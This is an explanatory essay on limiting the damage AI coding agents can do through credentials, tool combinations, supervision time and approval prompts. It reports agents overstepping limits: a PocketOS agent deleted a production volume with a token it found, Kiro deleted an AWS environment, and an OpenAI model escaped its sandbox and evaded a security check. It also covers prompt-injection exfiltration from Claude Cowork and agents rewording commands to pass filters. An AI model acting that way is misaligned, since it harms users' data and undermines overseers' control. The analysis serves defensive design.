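Crane's first demand is a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not meet that standard, because an agent can type a name as easily as send a command. Sending a text message or email to a person might meet it, but would have prevented the damage only if that person had read the message and refused, rather than approving it unread.

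Railway now keeps volumes deleted through its API for 48 hours. Its dashboard already did this so that customers could change their minds, but API deletions used to take effect immediately. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, so the delay would have left ample time to undo it. The disruption might have lasted less than an hour instead of three days.

Separate backups would have limited the data loss to whatever had changed since the last copy, though they would not have stopped the deletion. With a daily backup stored elsewhere that the token could not access, PocketOS could have lost at most one day of reservations instead of the three months it feared losing. Railway had off-site copies, but Crane did not know whether they could help him and could not restore them himself, so his customers had to wait.

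The delay looks like the best single change for this kind of failure, because it works whichever credential the agent finds. It would not stop an agent from copying the customers' records and sending them to someone else. To prevent that, PocketOS would have needed a narrower token or a limit on where the agent could send data.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a smaller incident in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that one AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to it. According to these people, Kiro had determined that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated such tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. The changes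 would normally have needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it.

Amazon published a reply that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the event was extremely limited and affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customers had contacted the company about it. Amazon argued that the same problem could arise with any developer tool or manual action. It had earlier told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, which made this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

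Amazon says the permissions were too broad and that any tool with the same role could have caused the same outage. This reply restates the first premise, that permissions limit the damage whatever goes wrong. The worst a role can do is indeed the same whether an agent, a script or a tired engineer is using it.

Amazon gives less support for its claim about likelihood. It told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it has not published its internal report on the incident either. An engineer working by hand with the same permission to delete the environment might have tried something milder first. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small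 but entirely foreseeable". The employee was also referring to a second incident, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to agents. If the rule means a colleague must approve who receives access, the remedy addresses permissions, which Amazon says were at fault. If a colleague must approve each change, Amazon has also reduced how much an agent can do on its own, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that autonomy was not an issue.

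At both PocketOS and AWS, the people in charge thought the credential allowed less than it did. In each case, the damage stayed within the effective permissions, as the first premise requires, but an estimate of the blast radius based on the nominal permissions would have been too low.

### Reading, writing and expiry

A common way to limit an agent is to let it read but not write. How safe this is depends on what the agent can read. Read access alone cannot delete a database, but a file that contains a password gives the agent access to whatever the password opens. This is a risk even if the rest of the data is not confidential. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume using a credential it found in an ordinary project file. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration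 files, notes and logs, all of which a coding agent is likely to read.

The lifetime of a credential matters for the same reason. Most API tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them, so a token that never expires stays dangerous for as long as any copy of it exists. If PocketOS's token had expired an hour after someone last changed a domain, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it in the file. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach.

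A short lifetime limits how long an agent can use a credential, but not what it can do in that time. An agent with a token valid for one minute can still send a command that takes nine seconds. NIST also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. This protects against a thief on another machine, but probably less well against an agent on the developer's own computer, which might be able to use the key too.

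### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can log in to a service as its user or as itself. Many developers run agents under their own accounts because it is convenient, and the agent can then do everything the developer can. According to NIST, this also makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what, since the records show only the developer's name. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, with a link to the person or system that operates it.

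A separate identity is not enough by itself. The agent in Goel's third scenario had its own account and became a confused deputy because that account could read more than the agent's users could. Goel suggests on-behalf-of tokens, which let the agent act with the user's authority but not exceed it.

The difference is easy to see with sets. Let U be what the user may do and A what the agent's own account may do. An agent that logs in as its user can do everything in U, including things irrelevant to its task. An agent that always uses its own account can do everything in A, whoever is asking. With delegation, a service allows an action only if both are entitled to it, which leaves

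A ∩ U.

Suppose the payments company's agent is allowed to use the staging database but not the production one. If a senior engineer with access to both gives it a task, the agent can reach only staging. If an intern with access to neither gives it the same task, the agent can reach neither.

Delegated authority can still be exploited through prompt injection. Hidden text in an issue can direct the agent to misuse anything inside A ∩ U, because the engineer delegated that authority. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that NIST considers several measures necessary together to stop a confused deputy, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions that follow fixed rules instead of the model's judgement.

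These principles, published in October 2026, come from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project began in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026). The paper considers OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and SPIFFE, which issues verifiable identities to running programs. One of the three uses it proposes is agents that develop and deploy software. It also asks for comments on open questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and how to connect the agent's identity to the person who approved the action.

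The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Under the ten principles that followed, every agent is an accountable identity in its own right, with minimal, temporary and revocable access. Biometric Update reports that NIST accepts that current standards do not yet satisfy all ten. The project has not yet produced its planned demonstrations and practice guide, so companies have sensible requirements but no reference design that NIST has built and tested. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, invites comments on a rolling basis (SI stands for "super intelligence", which US federal agencies must now use in place of AI).

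### Whether narrow permissions make agents useless

Developers who give agents broad access often do so because nobody knows in advance exactly which files, services and commands a task will require, and an agent that stops whenever it lacks a permission saves little time. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable".

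Goel's experiment offers a little evidence on whether restricting an agent makes it less likely to complete its task. In one scenario the task needed only the tools for reading and writing files, yet the agent used the shell in four runs out of ten. When Goel removed the unnecessary tools, this stopped, and the number of successful runs fell from seven to six, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Removing the secrets from the environment, as described above, did not reduce the number of successful runs. Some restrictions may therefore have little effect on an agent's success, although four artificial scenarios are weak evidence about a large company's systems.

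Even when a company can't predict what an agent will need, it can grant very few permissions at the start and let the agent request more later, with each addition lasting only for the task. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets a program request permission for a specific action instead of a broad category of access.

The second half of the objection is that people will approve such requests anyway, and NIST warns that frequent requests lead users to click "allow" without thinking. But people often grant broad access when they create a token, before the agent has asked for anything. Crane created a token for a minor job, and Railway's process made the broadest token the easiest to create. He did not knowingly approve an agent's request for power over his production data. Making the narrowest token the default would help even when users never read the options.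 An administrator can also limit what any request can obtain, so that a careless approval grants only what the administrator has already judged acceptable.

Refusing an agent access can itself set off a failure. The PocketOS incident began when the agent's credentials did not work and it went looking for others. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find "orphaned credentials", which people have left behind and forgotten, and use them to gain more access. A company that tightens an agent's nominal permissions but leaves old tokens in its files could therefore see more agents searching for other credentials, so it makes sense to remove the old tokens first.

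### The payments agent with different credentials

The table below keeps the payments agent's task, tools and supervision the same and changes only its credentials. As before, the costs are invented, the agent has no internet access and cannot reach the backups, and a person reviews its code.

| Credentials the agent can use | What it can damage | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond its private copy of the repository | The copy | $100 |
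| A password to a temporary test database made for this task | The copy and the test database | $200 |
| The staging password, with no other credentials in staging | The copy and the staging database | $9,700 |
| The staging password, with a read-only production password in staging | The copy and the staging database | $9,700, plus the cost of any leak |
| The staging password, with a production password in staging that can delete records | The copy and both databases | $405,700 |

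In each of the last three rows, the company has given the agent only the staging password, so an administrator who looked only at what the company had granted would see no difference between them. The $396,000 difference comes from one line in a settings table.

The company could keep the nightly job but give it a new password each night, valid for one hour. How much this reduces the risk would depend on how long the agent works. A 20-minute task that starts at a random time of day has about a one in 18 chance of overlapping with that hour, since (60 + 20)/1,440 is about 0.056. An agent that runs for a full day will certainly overlap with it, and during that hour its blast radius is still $405,700. Giving the job an account that can read sample records but not delete anything would be safer, and the job would work just as well.

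The second row may be the best answer to the complaint about usefulness. The agent needs a database to run the failing test, but not the one ten colleagues depend on. If it ruins a temporary database, an engineer spends an hour making another, which adds $100 to the worst outcome. If the agent also has its own account, the company can revoke its access as soon as something looks wrong without locking out the engineer who assigned the task.

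## Tools and connections, alone and in combination

An agent can't use a credential without a tool for presenting it to a service, so its reach depends on its tools as well as its credentials. According to the second premise of the argument, adding a tool never shrinks that reach. How much a new tool adds depends mostly on which tools the agent already has.

Suppose an agent has one tool that looks up customers' records and another that posts messages to a public web page. With only the lookup tool, it can see private data but can't send it anywhere. With only the posting tool, it can publish but has nothing private to publish. With both, it can publish the records. Write R(T) for everything an agent with the set of tools T can do. Then

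R({lookup, post}) ⊇ R({lookup}) ∪ R({post}),

and the leak belongs to the set on the left but to neither of the sets on the right. A reviewer could examine each tool separately, judge both correctly, and still miss the leak.

### Counting the combinations

The order in which an agent uses its tools matters, because looking up a record and then posting it causes a leak, while posting before the lookup does not. An agent with n tools has n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different tools, so doubling the number of tools more than quadruples the number of pairs. There are 6 pairs for 3 tools, 30 for 6 and 132 for 12.

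Most of these pairs are harmless, because a pair is dangerous only if the first tool produces something that the second can do harm with. Suppose 2 of the 12 tools read private data and 1 sends data outside the company. Then only 2 × 1 = 2 of the 132 pairs can leak private data. A thirteenth tool adds 24 pairs, none of which can leak private data if the tool formats code, but two of which can if it also sends data outside the company. A team will therefore learn more by noting what each tool can read, change and send than by counting tools.

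Checking pairs of tools is only a start, since some harmful sequences need three or four tools, and one "tool" may have several functions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, recommends reviewing capabilities "alone and in combination". It notes that a single familiar service can offer actions with very different risks, such as searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company. Three connectors with four such actions each give an agent 12 capabilities, and so 132 ordered pairs. An update may also give a read-only connector write access, so a dangerous combination can appear without anyone at the company adding a tool. Anthropic considers this a particular problem with tools on remote servers, which can change at any time after a customer approves them, whereas a company can inspect a local tool and pin its version.

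*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) tested how much reviewers miss when they check tools one at a time. Five automated reviewers, including code scanners and language models acting as judges, flagged none of 32 ordinary developer tools. Shah and Kathrotia then gave agents tasks in which the same tools, used in sequence, would do harm such as leaking credentials or overwriting database files. Three versions of Google's Gemini Flash model, tested in 354 trials each, completed the harmful sequence 72.9% to 84.5% of the time.

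The reviewers were almost certain to score zero, because the tools contained no malicious code to find. The success rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers wrote the tasks to lead to harm. No tool was bad by itself, and the same 32 tools also served 100 legitimate tasks in the benchmark, so a company could not have solved the problem by banning bad tools.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

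The best-known warning about a particular combination is Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can make the agent send the private data to an attacker. Taking away any one of the three prevents the theft.

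A single connector can be enough, as in Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests that outsiders can see. He notes that makers of AI products had promptly fixed nearly all the flaws of this kind that researchers reported, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. But no maker can do this when a user combines tools from several companies.

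Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which appeared that October, builds on the trifecta. It states that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the agent, such as a file, a record or a bank balance. If a task requires A, B and C together, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the company needs another reliable check.

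The two rules differ most over harm that involves no theft. For example, an agent might read bug reports from strangers and be able to delete production records, but have no way to send data out of the company. It lacks one ingredient of the trifecta, yet a hidden instruction in a bug report could make it wipe the database. Under the Rule of Two, this agent has all three properties and needs supervision. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomes the change and concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft.

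Meta says that the Rule of Two does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. One of its hypothetical examples is an internal coding agent that can change some production systems and works with little human intervention, because a filter based on authorship keeps untrustworthy text away from it. This agent has B and C but not A, so it satisfies the rule, but it can still delete the data in those systems if it misreads its task. The PocketOS agent did something similar, and nobody has suggested that a stranger's text prompted it.

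| Unsupervised agent | Possible harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads strangers' bug reports and private records, can send data out | Theft of the records | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reads strangers' bug reports, can delete production records, cannot send data out | Deletion on a stranger's instruction | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Reads only trusted text, can delete production records | Deletion by mistake | Permitted | Permitted |
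| Reads strangers' bug reports and private records, cannot change or send anything | A misleading answer to its user | Permitted | Permitted |

Any agent with the trifecta also has A, B and C, so Meta's rule is stricter for unsupervised agents. It is more lenient for supervised agents, because Meta accepts the combination if someone approves what the agent does, while Willison tells people who mix tools to avoid it entirely.

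Of the three properties, B and C determine the blast radius, while A affects how likely a harmful instruction is to arrive. Removing A therefore eliminates one cause of failure but, unlike removing B or C, doesn't shrink the blast radius. Meta's coding agent is safe from prompt injection if the filter works, but the worst outcome is still the loss of every production system the agent can change.

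For coding agents, A is also the hardest property to remove. An open-source project that hid strangers' text from its agent would hide most of its bug reports. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article from the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the abilities people want from agents lead to the dangerous combination, and calls this "the architectural cost of usefulness".

Meta suggests that an agent could switch configurations during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then lose outside communication when it enters internal systems. This would prevent data theft. But any malicious instructions the agent had read online would remain in its context and could lead it to damage the internal systems if it had permission to change them. To be safe, the switch would have to remove that permission too.

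### When one tool contains the others

A shell is equivalent to a large collection of narrower tools. An agent with a shell can already list files, search them, edit them and run tests. A separate tool for running tests may be convenient, but it adds nothing to the agent's reach. In symbols, if everything that a tool t can do already lies in R({shell}), then

R({shell, t}) = R({shell}).

The exception is a narrow tool with access the shell lacks, for instance because it has its own credential or runs outside the agent's sandbox.

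A network connection can greatly increase the damage an agent with a shell can do. Without one, the shell can read every file on the machine but can't send any of them elsewhere. With one, the agent can leak everything it can read and use any outside service it finds a credential for. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted outbound access can bypass higher-level controls. For example, even if a company requires approval before the agent uses its email tool, the agent could still send the same data from the shell.

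Two narrow tools can also combine to give an agent something close to a shell. Tests are programs, so an agent that can edit code and run the tests can execute any code it writes, with all the access the test environment has. Ark, the small teaching agent, avoids this because its user must approve a change before it takes effect.

Some teams keep the shell but filter the text of its commands. Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 30 harmful tasks that depended on the shell. The agents completed 17 tasks without the filter and 19 with it, because the model reworded blocked commands until they passed. The difference of two tasks could be chance, but the filter clearly didn't help.

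### What an allowed domain permits

Companies often restrict an agent's network access with an allowlist, a list of the domains (such as example.com) it may connect to. In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs on the user's desktop and has such a list. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an outsider could still get files out.

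Cowork's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it. In the demonstration, hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload other files from the user's folder to an attacker's account on that service. The upload went through because its destination was on the allowlist. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, classed the case as an example of the lethal trifecta, and it does contain all three ingredients, with an approved domain as the route for sending data out.

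Anthropic writes that it had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now finds it better to think of it as a grant of capabilities. Allowing a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. Cowork needed the domain in order to consult the model, but the same domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account. If D is the set of allowed domains and F(d) is the set of functions available at domain d, then the agent receives

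⋃ F(d), taken over every d in D,

although its task may need only one function from each. For instance, a company that allows a code-hosting site so that its agent can download packages may also have allowed the agent to publish there. The owner of a domain can add functions later, too, and the agent's reach then grows while the allowlist stays the same.

Anthropic fixed this by checking each request's credential as well as its destination. Requests from Cowork to Anthropic's service now pass only if they carry the credential issued to that session, so uploads to a stranger's account fail. The fix covers one domain, which Anthropic owns. A company with 20 outside domains on its allowlist would have to check what each one permits, and might be unable to restrict some of them.

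PromptArmor attributes the flaw to "known-but-unresolved" weaknesses in the environment where Claude runs code, while Anthropic lists it among the risks the company missed. The flaw was shown in a demonstration, which established what an outsider could have done with Cowork but not whether anyone had done it.

McKerchar says that comprehensive limits on outgoing traffic can keep an agent out of the lethal trifecta entirely, but make it less useful. The Cowork case shows that, to be comprehensive, these limits must cover functions as well as domains. He expects strict lists to be hard to maintain across many agents because any function a company removes may be one that some task needs.

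### One component and ten agents

Agents that belong to different people can also be connected through the software they work on. Several developers may be writing programs that call the same service, and their agents read its error messages to fix bugs. Whoever controls the service has no access to the developers' machines, but the agents do, and they may act on what the service returns. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, measured how many agents one hostile component could affect this way.

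Their experiment had ten coding agents, each working for a different developer, and one shared service controlled by a malicious developer. The service had ten endpoints (addresses that a program can call), each with a different attack, and each agent reached one of them during its assigned task. The researchers counted an agent as compromised only if it completed the harmful action, such as sending out a fake key they had planted. They ran 15 such deployments for each of three models. On average, the attacks compromised 84.7% of the agents with GPT-5.4-mini, 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.7% with Codestral-2508.

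Fu and colleagues call this share the blast radius, a narrower use of the term. It counts agents and ignores how much harm each one does, so an agent that reveals a network address counts as much as one that gives away a key. If ten agents can each do $100 of damage and all ten are compromised, the share is 100% and the damage is at most $1,000. If only one is compromised, but it holds the payments company's production password, the share is 10% and the damage could reach $405,700. The measure is also an average, and the worst case in this experiment was ten agents out of ten from the start.

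The shared component seems to have exposed more agents to attack without changing each agent's odds of being compromised. When the researchers tested agents one at a time on the Python version of their application, the same ten attacks succeeded in 84.7% of trials with GPT-5.4-mini and 98.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same rates as in the ten-agent test. The experiment didn't vary the number of agents or the tools they had, so it doesn't show how quickly damage grows as a company adds either.

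The setting was also artificial. The agents ran in a simple research harness and worked on a small to-do list application with fake credentials, and no person could step in once a task had begun. In single-agent tests with commercial products, the attack success rate fell to 61.3% for Codex and 58.7% for Claude Code. Fu and colleagues did not report a ten-agent test of these products, but at those rates about six agents in ten would be compromised. They expect the weakness to appear in larger projects but do not claim that their percentages would hold there.

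### Narrow tools in place of a shell

Replacing a shell with narrow tools reduces the blast radius, as in OWASP's file-writing example. Even twelve narrow tools may well give an agent less reach than one shell, so a long list of tools is not necessarily a bad sign.

McKerchar describes a strict version that he calls a sealed tool. The agent chooses the tool and fills in a few fixed fields, and a separate program holds the credential and makes the request. The agent never sees the credential and can't change where the request goes. He recommends starting with the three to five most sensitive connections, such as cloud providers and payment gateways.

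An agent with sealed tools can't improvise, and someone has to define a tool for every service it uses. Sealing a tool also doesn't prevent misuse of its intended function. An agent with a sealed refund tool can still issue refunds to the wrong people, so the payment system also needs a limit on amounts. If the agent keeps a shell that can reach the same service by another route, the sealed tool may provide no protection.

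An easier approach is to leave the tools unchanged and tell the model not to take dangerous actions. When Fu and colleagues gave agents a detailed security policy of this kind, attacks succeeded in only 6.0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.3% with GPT-5.4-mini. But the agents also completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests, respectively. Changing a file's permissions, for example, can be a proper repair or an act of sabotage, and a rule against changing permissions blocks both.

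Shah and Kathrotia built a system that instead restricts how an agent combines tools. It grants permissions for one tool at a time, withdraws them when the tool finishes, and tracks where data came from, so that one tool can't send out a secret that another has read. The tracking is necessary because the tools share files, and data stays in a file after the permission is withdrawn. Agents completed 98 of 100 legitimate tasks with the system and 91 without it, and the system stopped nearly all the harmful sequences. Shah and Kathrotia ran these tests themselves, on their own tasks. If the result holds up elsewhere, limiting how an agent combines its tools reduces its usefulness much less than forbidding whole kinds of action.

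### Changing only the payments agent's tools

In the table below, the payments agent always has the staging password, and the staging database contains no other credentials. The task and the human review of the agent's code also stay the same. The costs are again invented. The staging database holds sample records of 2,000 real customers, and leaking them would cost $50 per customer, or $100,000 in total. For simplicity, a leak of the code alone costs nothing, and staging accepts connections only from inside the company, so an outsider can't use the password.

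| Tools | Worst outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit files in the private copy | The agent ruins the copy | $100 |
| The same, plus looking up staging records | It ruins the copy | $100 |
| Read and edit files, plus sending messages outside | It ruins the copy | $100 |
| Read and edit files, look up staging records, send messages outside | It ruins the copy and leaks the records | $100,100 |
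| Read and edit files, run the tests | It ruins the copy and wipes staging | $9,700 |
| A shell with no outside connection | It ruins the copy and wipes staging | $9,700 |
| The same shell, plus a tool for running the tests | It ruins the copy and wipes staging | $9,700 |
| The same shell, plus an outside connection | It ruins the copy, wipes staging and leaks the records | $109,700 |

Neither the lookup tool nor the messaging tool increases the worst-case loss by itself, but together they increase it by $100,000. If the company approved one in March and the other in June, the March reviewer would see no increase, and the June reviewer would see the $100,000 increase only by checking what the agent already had.

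Letting an agent that can edit files also run tests raises the worst outcome from $100 to $9,700, because the agent can write a test that connects to staging and deletes what is there. If the agent already has a shell, being able to run tests doesn't make the worst outcome any worse.

The agent has to edit code and run tests to do its job well, so $9,700 is a realistic figure with these credentials. It needs an outside connection only if the repair requires a new package, which an engineer could install before the agent starts.

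## Time without supervision and the value of human approval

The nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed that hours are a poor measure of the danger from an unchecked agent. This qualifies the argument's third premise, that an agent can do more damage the longer it runs unchecked.

### What "unsupervised time" can mean

Suppose the payments agent spends 20 minutes on a task and makes 60 tool calls that nobody reviews. In one call, it adds a line to the project's instruction file that allows it to skip the refund tests. The agent reads this file at the start of every task. An engineer notices the line two weeks later, after the agent has completed 200 more tasks. "Unsupervised time" could refer to the 20 minutes, the 60 tool calls, the two weeks or the 200 tasks.

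| Quantity | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | How long the agent works before it stops | 20 minutes |
| Actions between checks | How many tool calls it makes before anyone reviews them | 60 |
| Detection delay | The time from a harmful action until someone or something stops the agent | Two weeks |
| Persistent state | What a session leaves behind for later sessions to use | One line, read in 200 tasks |

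Limiting every run to 30 minutes would not have changed the outcome. Ending a session normally clears the model's context, including any mistaken belief or hostile instruction in it, but anything the agent has saved remains. Anthropic warns that a growing share of what an agent reads carries over between sessions, in its memory, instruction files and working folders. An injected instruction that reaches one of these places re-enters the context each time the agent starts.

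### The chance of at least one harmful action

Suppose each action has a probability p of being harmful, and that one action's outcome has no bearing on the next. The chance that n actions are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, a figure chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results.

| Actions between checks | Chance of at least one harmful action |
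|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |

Time doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls in ten minutes has the same chance of causing harm as one that makes them over a whole day.

In ordinary use, n is usually at the low end of this table. Anthropic found that between October and April, a prompt from a Claude Code user set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. According to Vaughan's summary in an article of the same name (2026), the median session had 13 tool calls, and one in ten had more than about 111.

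Real errors tend to cluster. An agent that mistakes the production database for a test database will probably keep treating it as one, so one mistake leads to many harmful actions. Suppose the agent misreads one task in 100, each action in a misread task has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the other 99 tasks are harmless. The average p is still 0.001, but the chance of any harm in a task of 100 actions is about 1%, rather than the 9.5% it would be if errors were independent. The misread task contains about ten harmful actions, so a check after the first few would prevent most of the damage. If the same number of errors were spread over many tasks, stopping one task would prevent much less.

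The probability p can also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which would raise p. But an agent may also notice and repair an early mistake.

### Damage as a rate multiplied by a delay

The formula gives the chance of a harmful action but not its cost. A simple model of the damage is

D = L + rT,

where L is the loss that occurs immediately, r is the further damage per hour and T is the detection delay in hours. D can never exceed the blast radius.

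Suppose the payments agent introduces an error that produces wrong balances, and each hour the error goes undetected adds $500 to the cost of correcting them. Here L is zero. An automatic check that compares the accounts every hour would limit the cost to $500. If an engineer finds the error the next morning, after 15 hours, the cost is $7,500, and if a monthly audit finds it after 720 hours, the cost is $360,000. If the agent finished its work in the first minute, limiting its run time would not have reduced any of these costs.

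The deletion of the production database has a large L and a large r. The earlier estimate of $405,700 assumed that engineers began the repair at once. If the deletion happened at 2 a.m. and nobody noticed until 8 a.m., six more hours of outage at $20,000 an hour would bring the total to $525,700. An estimate of blast radius therefore has to account for how long a failure could go unnoticed.

When someone publishes a secret, L may account for almost all the damage, so quick detection helps little. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions reduces L, provided someone notices the deletion in time.

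### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January.

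The rise stayed smooth when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the rise came partly from users trusting the tool more and giving it larger tasks, and not only from greater capability. It concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people allow them. If so, the length of a run is partly a choice, as the fourth premise of the argument assumes.

Cloud agents run for longer. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's cloud agent had opened in public projects between August and November 2025. The median first run contained 35 rounds of reasoning and tool use and lasted 14.9 minutes. This duration is about 20 times that of the median Claude Code turn, although it covers a whole assigned task rather than one turn in a conversation.

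In 58% of these pull requests, no developer sent the agent back to do more work. Of the 2,729 in this group that developers merged (accepted into the project), 46% had no comments or changes from a developer. So about one in six of all these pull requests went into a project without any visible human contribution after the task was set. Some developers probably read the code and had nothing to add, which would leave no record.

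People still start most of this work. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud agent sessions on GitHub up to September 2026, attributes 1.9% of sessions to failed automated jobs and 0.3% to security, quality or coverage alerts. Another 10.8% came through programming interfaces, chat or outside services, and some of these may have started automatically. Most of the rest began with a request from someone who presumably expected to see the result.

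Many of the longer figures quoted for agents measure something other than time without supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated a "time horizon" of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which means that the model succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person that long. The figure describes how difficult the tasks are. An agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes, or spend five hours on something a person could do in ten minutes. METR also tests models without human interaction or real consequences. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* uses METR's work to frame its account of a long Codex session. METR's work suggests that agents can take on larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show how long people leave them alone.

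### Incidents with a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when staff tried an internal model designed to work for very long periods. During one evaluation, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It got past its sandbox restrictions and also published them as a pull request on GitHub, following the public project's own instructions. The model took about an hour to find a way out, whereas earlier models had given up at that point.

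This is good evidence for the third premise, because the model reached something after an hour that it could not reach at the start. Time alone was not enough, though, since earlier models would presumably have gained little from an extra hour. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but even the short detection delay gave other participants in the project time to see the method and use it in their own submissions.

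In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve, and evaded a security check that had blocked its first attempt. OpenAI points out that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and trained it to follow instructions better on long runs. It also built a monitor that checks the whole series of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations that had led to trouble, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

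One of the low-severity misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which timed out before it ran. "Low severity" fairly describes the damage done, but it is a poor guide to the damage the command could have caused. OpenAI gives no incident rates, so its account shows that such failures happen in real use but not how often.

### What people do with approval prompts

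Approval prompts are meant to ensure that a person reviews every action, but they work only if the person reads them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue, meaning that people who see many prompts stop paying attention to them.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users approve requests without checking them. If 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual requests, which is stronger evidence, although people may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

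Anthropic reduced permission prompts by 84% when it gave Claude Code a sandbox in which the agent can act without asking. Each remaining prompt is more likely to concern something that matters.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. These users let the agent take more actions between checks and rely on noticing mistakes sooner. This is reasonable when mistakes are easy to reverse, but watching closely does not protect against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

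### An automatic reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in 2026. It replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow each action. The company began making it the default in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes it as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone at the company uses it.

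Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions, such as opening a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run unchecked, because developers can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the classifier. Its quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged.

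The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and hostile text in a file cannot reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans tool output for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent if it finds any.

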